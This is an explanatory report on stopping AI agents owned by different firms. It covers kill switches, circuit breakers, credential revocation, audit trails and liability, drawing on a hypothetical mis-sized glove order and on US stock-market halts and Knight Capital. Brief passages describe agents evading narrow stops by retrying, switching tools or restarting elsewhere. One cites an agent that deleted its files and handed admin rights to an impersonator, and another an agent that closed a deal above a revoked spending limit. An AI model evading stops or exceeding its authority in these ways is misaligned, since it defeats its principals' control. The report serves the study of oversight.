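# Fail-safe controls for AI agents run by different organisations: kill switches, circuit breakers, audit trails and liability

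## Fail-safe controls and why separate ownership weakens them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans a task, acts through software tools, checks the result and continues with little human involvement. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims, and some now use them to deal with other companies. Walmart has agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with its suppliers, and freight operators including DHL and Ryder use agents from HappyRobot to agree rates with carriers. The other party is still usually a person. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents on both sides of such deals before long.

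A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The provider develops and supplies the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. Inside the agent, the model produces text and a separate program turns that text into actions, often on another firm's computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, explains that this separation gives people a way to stop the agent. When a model is told to send an email, it only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. Because that program is ordinary software, people can stop it by withdrawing a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

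Fail-safe controls limit harm after ordinary safeguards, such as testing and human approval, have failed. Two of them, circuit breakers and kill switches, work while the harm is under way, and stock exchanges have used both for years. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem at the time, but someone must have chosen the right quantity and threshold beforehand. A kill switch lets a person halt a particular agent, model or service, so it works only as fast as that person learns of the problem and decides to act.

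The other two controls are used mainly after something has gone wrong. An audit trail records who did what, when and under whose authority, so that investigators can reconstruct events. A liability rule is a legal rule that determines who pays for a harm and what the injured party must prove. Liability can also help prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to set a lower spending limit or keep a person in the approval step. This incentive acts on the firm rather than the agent because, as Reid and colleagues note, dismissal and lawsuits do not deter software. A liability rule therefore depends on somebody establishing which agent, and which principal, caused the outcome.

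### One mistaken order, three firms

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer needs 2,000 pairs of work gloves, and its purchasing agent orders 2,000 units from a supplier's sales agent. A unit is one pair in the buyer's system but a carton of 50 pairs in the supplier's. The sales agent accepts the order and asks a carrier's booking agent for transport. The booking agent reserves two trucks for 50 pallets, although the gloves the buyer needs would fit on one pallet. Prices come from a standing contract and the invoice follows at the end of the month, so the order shows no total price that would reveal the mistake. The buyer's and carrier's agents run on a model from provider A, and the supplier's agent runs on a model from provider B.

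Reid and colleagues call this kind of mistake semantic divergence: two organisations use the same field name to mean different things. A shared message format does not fix this, because the difference is in what the field means to each organisation. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, and no alarm goes off.

Nobody is well placed to see the error. The buyer's staff see a confirmed order for the 2,000 units they wanted, and the supplier's staff see a large but valid sale. The carrier knows about the fifty pallets but not what the buyer needs. Provider A may hold some of the text that passed through two of the three agents, but it has neither the contract nor the catalogue, and provider B has only the sales side. If the buyer's warehouse manager opens the carrier's delivery notice on Friday evening and reads "50 pallets", the manager will be the first person to know both what the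 buyer needed and how much is being delivered.

By then the agents have launched helpers. The purchasing agent has a sub-agent that watches glove stocks and reorders. The sales agent has one reserving cartons in the warehouse and another ordering replacement stock from a factory. The booking agent has one hiring the second truck from a subcontractor. What each party can now stop, and what carries on regardless, looks like this:

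| Who acts | What that party can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its purchasing agent and the accounts that agent uses | The accepted order, the supplier's packing, the trucks; the reordering sub-agent, unless the shutdown reaches it |
| Supplier | Its sales agent; its own packing, if staff step in | The factory order and the truck booking; the two sub-agents, unless the shutdown reaches them |
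| Carrier | Its booking agent; its own truck, if staff step in | The subcontractor's truck; the supplier's agent may also book another carrier |
| Provider A | New model output for the buyer's and carrier's agents | Requests already sent; the supplier's agent, which runs on provider B's model |
| Provider B | New model output for the supplier's agent | Requests already sent; the buyer's agent, which may take the silence for a failure and order again elsewhere |

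None of these stops cancels the order. To cancel it, the buyer needs people at the supplier and the carrier to agree, or has to go through a dispute procedure or a court. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility: once an agent commits its principal to another organisation, the principal cannot withdraw the commitment alone, and any recovery takes as long as people or legal processes take. Perez likewise writes that messages, payments, orders and altered records remain after any halt, wherever in the system somebody applies it.

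When someone terminates a parent agent, any sub-agents that keep running become orphans, with nothing supervising them. Reid and colleagues suggest having the parent pass its shutdown signal down to every sub-agent (recursive shutdown), giving sub-agents a fixed lifespan, and capping how many can run at once. A competent firm can do all of this for its own sub-agents, but it does little for the buyer here. The supplier's agent is a counterparty that the purchasing agent has no authority to shut down, and the buyer has no list of what the supplier's agent has launched.

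Revocation, the withdrawal of the credentials or permissions through which an agent acts, has a similar weakness even inside one firm. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. Revocation therefore works only if some system checks the permission again when the agent acts.

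### How far one firm's control reaches

How badly the glove order goes wrong depends on what the three firms have agreed in advance. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The settings are singular governance, federated governance and open environments, or in plainer terms, single-owner, shared-rules and open.

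In the single-owner setting, one organisation governs every agent. If one group owned the factory, the glove warehouse and the trucks, an operations manager could halt all three agents, read all their logs and restore the last good state. Even that manager would usually depend on an outside company for the model itself. Reid and colleagues treat the firm and its vendor as jointly deploying a single agent. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but stopping the model itself still requires the vendor.

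In the shared-rules setting, several organisations accept common terms, either by mutual agreement or because a marketplace operator imposes them. Each firm still controls its own agents but gives up control of the system as a whole. The benefits depend on the terms. A shared vocabulary could have fixed the meaning of "unit". A rule that both agents restate the deal before committing could have shown somebody the figure "100,000 pairs". A clearance period, during which either principal may withdraw, would give the warehouse manager the weekend to do so. The operator could also run a circuit breaker that pauses any order fifty times the usual size, and keep a shared log to which each firm adds signed records.

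These arrangements have drawbacks. A clearance period delays every correct order along with the rare wrong one, and a shared vocabulary covers only the words someone thought to define. For circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues want the operator to hide the trigger conditions so that participants' agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But firms whose trade might be halted will want to know those conditions in advance, and it is hard to see how an operator could fully satisfy both demands.

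The open setting has no common authority. The three agents find one another on the public internet, nobody has defined a unit, and no operator can suspend anyone. The buyer controls only its own agent and may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues advise a firm in this position to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. The firm can then restrict its agent to actions that cannot do much damage, or keep the agent's freedom and join voluntary standards through which agents verify one another. A purchasing agent might be restricted by a low ceiling on any single commitment, but this removes much of the reason for having the agent.

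A firm can also move from one setting to another without deciding to. A company that builds a service chatbot for human customers is running a single-owner system until a customer sends an agent to talk to it. Nobody knows how often such mixtures go wrong. In industry consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, and companies seldom publish the failures they catch internally. The three settings are best read as a description of who could act, written while agents from different organisations still interact little.

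### Where a stop can act

Knowing which firm can act still leaves open where in the system it should act. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe a series of levels, from the physical hardware up to the software and communications through which an agent does things. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who need not have developed the technology or own it. Each level also allows narrow stops and broad ones. Six levels matter for the glove order:

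| Level | Who controls it | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or data centre | Data-centre operator or power utility; chip maker, for controls inside the processor | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building |
| Model service | Model provider | Block one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Agent software | Deployer, or the cloud company whose server runs the program | End one running agent | Shut down the server |
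| Credentials | Deployer, or the service that issued them | Withdraw one agent's right to pay | Close every agent account the firm has |
| Network | Network operator, or a firm's own network staff | Block one internet address | Cut off many addresses |
| Receiving service | The firm whose system the agent is calling | Refuse one agent's orders | Stop taking automated orders |

Broader stops disrupt more uninvolved users. If provider A withdrew its model to halt two agents, every other business using that model would lose it too. Narrow stops are easier to get around. Perez points out that a program cut off from one tool may retry, pick another tool or send the task by a different channel, and that someone can restart a program elsewhere after its server goes down. An effective stop may therefore require several owners to act together.

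No agent can run without electricity, the bottom layer of the stack. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that US authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. Officials would first have to find where the agent is physically running, and they would have no quick legal route if the companies refused to cooperate. Many data centres also have backup power on site, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Perez adds that using a power cut as a kill switch can corrupt the logs and so destroy the audit trail.

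At the top of the stack, the receiving service, a firm can refuse another firm's agent without the other firm's help and without knowing who owns the agent. Separate ownership therefore lets more parties stop part of the activity, though it leaves no single party able to stop all of it. The supplier's order system could have rejected the glove order if anyone had given it a basis for doing so.

Feldgoise and colleagues say that anyone ordering a stop should first establish where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. On Friday evening, the warehouse manager can partly answer the first question. The least disruptive intervention is probably a hold on the supplier's packing line, but the phone number the manager has is for a sales office that is closed until Monday.

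### Perez's four questions

The manager's difficulty is only partly technical. Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device, and that any arrangement for stopping a machine has to answer four questions:

- What can people stop, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
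- Whose knowledge counts in making or contesting that decision?

Even a simple emergency stop can fail. The red button beside an escalator halts the machine at once, anyone present may press it, the danger is in plain view and no expertise is needed. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later.

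Every answer is worse for the glove order. People can stop only parts of the activity, as the table of the three firms and two providers shows. Each firm may halt its own agent, but the supply contract probably gives the buyer no right to halt the supplier's. The evidence is a delivery notice and a phone call, and the supplier can't easily tell a buyer whose agent misread a unit from one that has changed its mind. The carrier's dispatcher may well have noticed fifty pallets going to a site that normally takes one, but that knowledge would not have counted, because nobody asked the dispatcher, who has no standing to query a customer's order.

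Perez describes this as a mismatch built into agentic systems. The party with legal authority to halt the system may lack the technical means, and the party best placed to recognise the danger may have neither the authority nor the means. The party that profits from continued operation, such as a supplier that has just made a very large sale, may not want to interrupt it. The mismatch also seems to matter in real cases, since Perez found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the AI harm incidents in the study. Several bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would settle some of these questions by law.

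### When stopping does harm

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. An escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders. The danger is far greater in a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure in check and a sudden cut can set off the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut plants down in a fixed order until they reach a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. On a railway the danger spreads, since one stopped train affects every train behind it. Perez uses these cases to show that the useful question is often what kind of stop a system can survive.

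An agent's safe state is harder to define because it changes from hour to hour. While the gloves are still in the supplier's warehouse, the safe course is to hold the packing and cancel the trucks. Once the trucks are on the road, it may be better to let them arrive and sort out the surplus on Monday than to strand two drivers with nowhere to unload. The purchasing agent may also be buying the filters that keep the factory's air breathable, and the booking agent may be halfway through moving a hospital's refrigerated medicines. A manager who kills either agent to stop the glove order could do more damage than the surplus would. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that the Act does not define one, and that no law in the study prescribes the order in which to carry out a stop.

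Anyone who can forge an effective stop command can use it to cause harm. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger, who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. If the three firms could halt each other's agents, the glove order would be easier to stop, but a competitor or thief who impersonated the warehouse manager could also stop genuine orders. Each firm would need a way to check within minutes, even on a Friday evening, that the caller is who they claim to be and is authorised to give that particular stop command.

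## Trading halts and kill switches in US stock markets

US stock exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have settled in advance when trading stops, and every exchange has to comply. No firm has to prove to another that it has the right to demand a stop. The traders have different owners, seldom know who is on the other side of a trade, and leave much of the work to software. Most of that software is narrower than an AI agent, since it only places and cancels orders. But these programs have been reacting to one another at high speed for years, and the controls on them have a long public record that includes some expensive failures.

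### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) begins with an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

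High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Each program worked roughly as its owner intended. The damage came from a loop across several firms, none of which could see all of it.

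The Flash Crash became a cascade when the fall spread from futures to individual shares. About one security in seven fell by more than 10%, and some traded at one cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the stock exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms. At about 2:45 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the main futures contract for five seconds because its price had quickly dropped 5%. The price steadied once trading resumed. Share trading never halted, because the stock market's own circuit breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow.

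The five-second pause took effect without anyone having to know who was selling or why, which was fortunate because people were still arguing about the cause of the crash years later. The US government alleged that a trader named Navinder Sarao had contributed to it with large orders he never meant to execute, and critics replied that those orders could hardly have caused it.

### How limit up-limit down works

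The SEC's response to the crash included a market-wide database of orders, tighter market-wide breakers and a new limit on how fast any one share can move. The exchanges run this last rule, known as limit up-limit down, under a joint agreement, the LULD Plan. Suppose that shares in a large company have been trading at around $40. The rule then works in four steps:

1. Two central data processors, which combine all the exchanges' prices into common feeds, calculate a reference price. This is the average price of the share's trades over the past five minutes, here $40.00. It changes only if the new average differs by at least 1%, so an average of $39.80 leaves it alone and an average of $39.20 replaces it.
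2. The processors set a band around the reference price. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, which gives $38.00 to $42.00. No exchange may carry out a trade outside the band.
3. A wave of selling uses up every buyer willing to pay $38.00 or more. The cheapest seller now asks exactly $38.00, while the best remaining buyer offers $37.90, which is too low to be allowed. The share enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take everything on offer at $38.00, or the sellers cancel, trading carries on.
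4. If neither happens, the exchange on which the company is listed declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five. Trading then resumes everywhere.

Smaller companies' shares have a 10% band, shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Because the reference price follows the market, the rule limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far. A share that slid evenly from $40 to $30 over a day would probably not trigger a pause.

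The listing exchange also has some discretion. If the best buyer offers $37.80 and the cheapest seller asks $38.40, the share may not trade, and the 15-second clock doesn't start because the seller has not come down to the edge of the band. The exchange may then declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. This gives its staff a kill switch for that share at every US exchange, in addition to the automatic rule.

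After more than a decade, the exchanges and the SEC still disagree about how wide the bands should be. In 2023 the exchanges asked to narrow the band, generally from 10% to 5%, for thinly traded exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets with shares that trade like a company's. When the exchanges studied trades that the narrower band would have blocked, they found that the price moved back within ten minutes more than 60% of the time, so investors who made those trades had probably got a bad price. Some objectors thought narrower bands would stop prices from reaching their natural level, and one warned that orders would pile up at the edge of the band and cause a jolt when trading resumed. The SEC's *Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2024) rejected the change because the exchanges had not met their burden of proof.

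### Halting every exchange at once

The market-wide circuit breaker halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its close on the previous day, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13% below that close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

A halt reaches every exchange through shared data feeds. One of the central processors receives a new value for the index every second. When the fall reaches 7%, the processor sends a breach message, and the listing exchanges then issue a halt message for each of their securities. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020 this procedure promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Options exchanges, whose own rules require them to halt too, stopped trading in about 900,000 options series. An exchange can't restart early to win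 business, because it waits for new price bands in each security, and those arrive only after the listing exchange has reopened that security.

Traders' programs keep running during a trading halt. Most of the exchanges owned by Cboe, one of the large exchange groups, still accept new orders and cancellations but hold them in a queue. The exchange receiving the orders applies the halt, so it needs no help from the programs' owners.

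Futures trade outside this arrangement. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange does not subscribe to the stock feeds, so its staff learn of a halt from a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange opens when a halt looks likely. In March 2020 they halted futures by hand about a minute after each breach, and some 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. Some options trading also continued after the breaches, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades under their rules on obvious errors. Such a rule would have helped the glove buyer in the earlier example, since it lets an exchange undo a completed deal without either party going to court.

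These procedures need regular testing. The data processors run four tests a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing for a 2019 test, the listing exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20% fall, a situation that had never arisen. They have since adopted the same procedure.

### The broker as gatekeeper

A halt begins only after prices have already moved a long way. The SEC therefore also requires checks before an order reaches an exchange, and it puts the duty on the broker. Automated traders generally reach the exchanges through a broker-dealer, a registered firm with a direct connection, unless they are one themselves. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, treats these firms as gatekeepers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the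 rule demands of them:

- The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set beforehand.
- It must block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is abnormal or because they duplicate earlier ones.
- It must keep a written description of these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

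Under this rule, a broker must have the controls for orders that go to the market under its identification, even when a customer directs its own trading. This gatekeeper principle is practical because a regulator can find the broker much more easily than the author of a program, and the broker can refuse the order.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule did not prevent the accident at Knight Capital, one of the best known in automated trading. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading volume in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

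The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the old function. On the morning of 1 August, customer orders arrived with the switch on. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

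In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault had lasted. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got much worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

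Knight owned the faulty program, the servers and the connection to the market, and it was losing its own money. It should have been the easiest case imaginable for a kill switch. The SEC traced the delay to several separate gaps:

- From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
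- When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing linked the limit to the flow of orders.
- The screen on which they saw the position gave no alarms and did not display the limits. It also ran late when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where these came from.
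- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had no answer to Perez's question about what evidence is enough to justify a stop. Its staff could see that something was badly wrong and had the authority and technical means to stop, but they looked for the cause first. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would not have required a diagnosis. One of Knight's trading groups already had a similar control, which shut down certain strategies automatically when losses passed a limit.

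Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, and settled without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was under 3% of what the accident had already cost. Having that much of its own money at risk gave Knight a strong financial reason to build a working stop, but it had not built one. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It responded by fixing that particular system. Liability rules depend on firms anticipating what a failure could cost them, and Knight did this badly even for losses it would bear itself.

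### Do halts calm a market?

A trading halt is meant to stop panic selling by giving people time to find out what is happening. The main objection is that traders who expect a halt will sell sooner, for fear of being unable to sell later. There is evidence for both effects, and much depends on how the halt is designed.

A safeguard that holds up trading in some securities can deprive traders in others of prices they rely on. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a slump in China, US exchanges declared 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, or about four each, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* attributes to an SEC commissioner an estimate that funds accounted for around 85% of all halts that day. A fund's shares are worth roughly what its holdings are worth, but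 safeguards against a sell-off had kept nearly half of the underlying securities from trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening. Without those prices, the funds' own prices plunged and set off repeated halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Missing prices cannot explain everything, since a large fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed shares also swung violently. A circuit breaker that pauses one firm's AI agents could similarly cut off information that other agents depend on.

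Thresholds can also be too tight. The first US market-wide halt came in October 1997, when the Dow was down only 4.5%. After trading reopened, the index kept falling and reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the rest of the day at a loss of about 7%. The MWCB Working Group reports a consensus afterwards that the two thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. The market's fall in the Flash Crash then stopped just short of 10%, and a further revision lowered the thresholds to today's levels.

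China repeated the 1997 design in January 2016. Its first threshold was 5%, and a second at 7% closed the market for the day. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities withdrew it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect the news.

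The current US thresholds faced their first test when the pandemic arrived in March 2020. The index crossed the 7% line on four days and never reached 13%:

| Date | Time the 7% halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

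The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became steadier. But the group consisted of the organisations that run the circuit breaker and some of the market's biggest traders. It also could not observe the same four days without halts, so it could not rule out that prices would have settled anyway.

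*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, explains the reasoning. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so holding shares through one is risky. As the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, some investors sell to avoid being caught, and others will buy only at a lower price. The price therefore falls further and swings more widely, which makes a halt more likely and gives the remaining investors more reason to sell, a process economists call the magnet effect.

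Chen and colleagues then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, tracking how far the market was from its next threshold. As that distance shrank, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased, much as the model predicted. Steep declines are usually volatile even without a breaker, so these results are consistent with the model but don't prove it.

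Other evidence points against a magnet effect. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' international trade body, studied the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without going on to 7%, and that after each halt it settled at a level with no obvious connection to the next threshold. The evidence on both sides is thin. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for anyone to rush, and nobody has data on the 20% threshold, where the fear of being locked in would presumably be greatest.

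The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hui Chen, the MIT economist who led the modelling study, told Vereckey that the threshold should be wider in markets that are normally volatile, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of such disorder in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. A breaker that followed these recommendations would be harder to build than the present one, which uses a single number that anybody can check.

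The magnet effect is also relevant to whether the operator of an agent marketplace should hide its thresholds. Stock exchanges publish theirs, so traders can see exactly how close the market is to a halt. Hiding the thresholds would make it harder for traders to rush to sell before a halt, but they would have to guess when they might be unable to trade, and some might sell even earlier.

### What agents outside finance lack

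A halt in share trading is also close to a safe state. The shares stay where they are and most people can wait 15 minutes, although the magnet effect shows that some badly want to avoid the wait. An agent halfway through moving refrigerated medicines has no similarly safe point at which to stop. Another difference is that stock market controls are enforceable because of four features that agents elsewhere mostly lack.

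The first is licensed membership. A firm cannot connect to a US exchange anonymously, and the SEC can fine a broker that neglects its controls, whereas anyone with a model account can start an agent. The nearest thing to a broker is probably a payment company, a cloud host or the model provider, because each could withhold something the agent needs. But each sees only its own part of the activity. A payment company could have capped the glove order if money had changed hands at the time, but it has no control over an agent that leaks documents or deletes files.

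Exchanges also have a common price, which every venue reads in the same way and which moves when something goes wrong. The glove traders could not even agree on what a unit was. A marketplace for agents might monitor order sizes, the money committed or the number of messages, and any of these would catch some failures, but none sums up what agents are doing the way an index sums up a falling market.

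The sixteen exchanges that had joined the limit up-limit down agreement by 2024 were also few enough to share data feeds and a conference call. AI agents, by contrast, deal with one another through email, websites and companies' ordering systems, and an agent refused in one place can try another.

The last feature is a regulator that can impose common rules. The SEC approves the exchanges' halt rules and can reject changes to them. The CFTC oversees futures, and the one-minute delay in March 2020 arose at the boundary between the two regulators. The Chicago exchange adjusted its price limits to match the stock market's thresholds, as a joint task force had recommended, but the change took until October, even though it involved only two mature regulators and a handful of exchanges that already spoke every week. Agents that work across industries and countries have no equivalent regulator.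 Reid and colleagues expect control over them to depend increasingly on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action, most of which still has to be built.

A private marketplace could supply all four features by contract, and Google DeepMind has proposed circuit breakers for agent markets of roughly this kind. But the rules would bind members only while they traded there. If the marketplace paused an order, the buyer's agent could still place it again on the supplier's website.

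## Audit trails across organisations: stock orders and agent purchases

A trading halt can take effect before anyone knows what went wrong. Finding out afterwards, and deciding who should pay, requires records from every firm involved. US rules require brokers and exchanges to send their records to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Companies that want AI agents to make purchases are building a looser system, in which each party signs its own part of the record and no central database collects the parts.

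### Why explaining the Flash Crash took months

SEC and CFTC staff published their account of the crash of 6 May 2010 at the end of that September. Regulators had plenty of data, but it was in systems that weren't designed to work together. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes these systems. For decades, regulators asked brokers for data on paper forms called blue sheets, and an electronic version followed in the late 1980s. It covers only completed trades, so it omits the cancelled orders that some forms of market manipulation rely on.

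A separate trail covered orders in Nasdaq shares, and another covered options. To combine the sources, staff had to convert them into one format and match records that might have no field in common. The SEC describes this work as slow, complex and prone to error.

In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single audit trail.

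### How the database follows an order

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares, and the broker passes the order to a larger firm that sends it to an exchange. The broker files one report to the CAT for receiving the order and another for sending it on. The larger firm does the same, and the exchange reports the order's arrival and the trade. Any change or cancellation produces another report. Each firm gives the order its own number. The CAT database matches these numbers at every handover, a method known as a daisy chain, and then assigns one identifier to all the reports about that order. A second code links the same customer's orders at different brokers.

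The sender and receiver both report a handover, so a missing report should show up as a mismatch. A group of trading firms has asked the SEC to drop this double reporting for orders sent to exchanges because the group considers it duplication. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether single reports would be less accurate.

Timestamps help put the reports in sequence, so the firms' clocks have to be synchronised. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports to stay within one second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the results for three years.

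Even then, one firm's clock could run 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, so their records would disagree by a tenth of a second. A trading program can act many times in that interval. The links between order numbers are a better guide to sequence, since an exchange can't receive an order before the broker sends it.

The CAT covers shares and options but not futures. The 2010 crash began with a sale of futures, so anyone investigating a similar crash would still have to combine the CAT's data with other records.

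### Who pays, and whose names it holds

The exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the rule and nearly eight years after the SEC approved their plan. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. One reason was that the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan had assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year.

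The 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly a dollar per million events at the 2024 volume, not counting what each firm spends on its own reporting. Part of the saving came from the SEC relaxing the deadlines for linking records, the requirement to reprocess late records, and the rules on storage.

The industry has repeatedly gone to court over these costs. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement the SEC had approved in 2023, but it left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court's main objection was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The exchanges kept the system running on reserves they had already collected.

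In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the replacement too. The case was still pending in late May, when another trade group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting them (SIFMA, *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

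Privacy concerns have made the trail less useful for tracing orders to customers. The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses and social security numbers in the database. The SEC exempted social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers from reporting in 2020, and the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it ended the collection of customer details altogether and let the exchanges delete those they held. The CAT now identifies a customer only by a code, and a regulator who wants a name must ask the broker for it.

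Some critics want to go further and strip retail investors' identifiers from the audit trail. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that these calls grew louder after a leak of SEC case files, and that the American Securities Association argued after the leak that personal data remained at risk.

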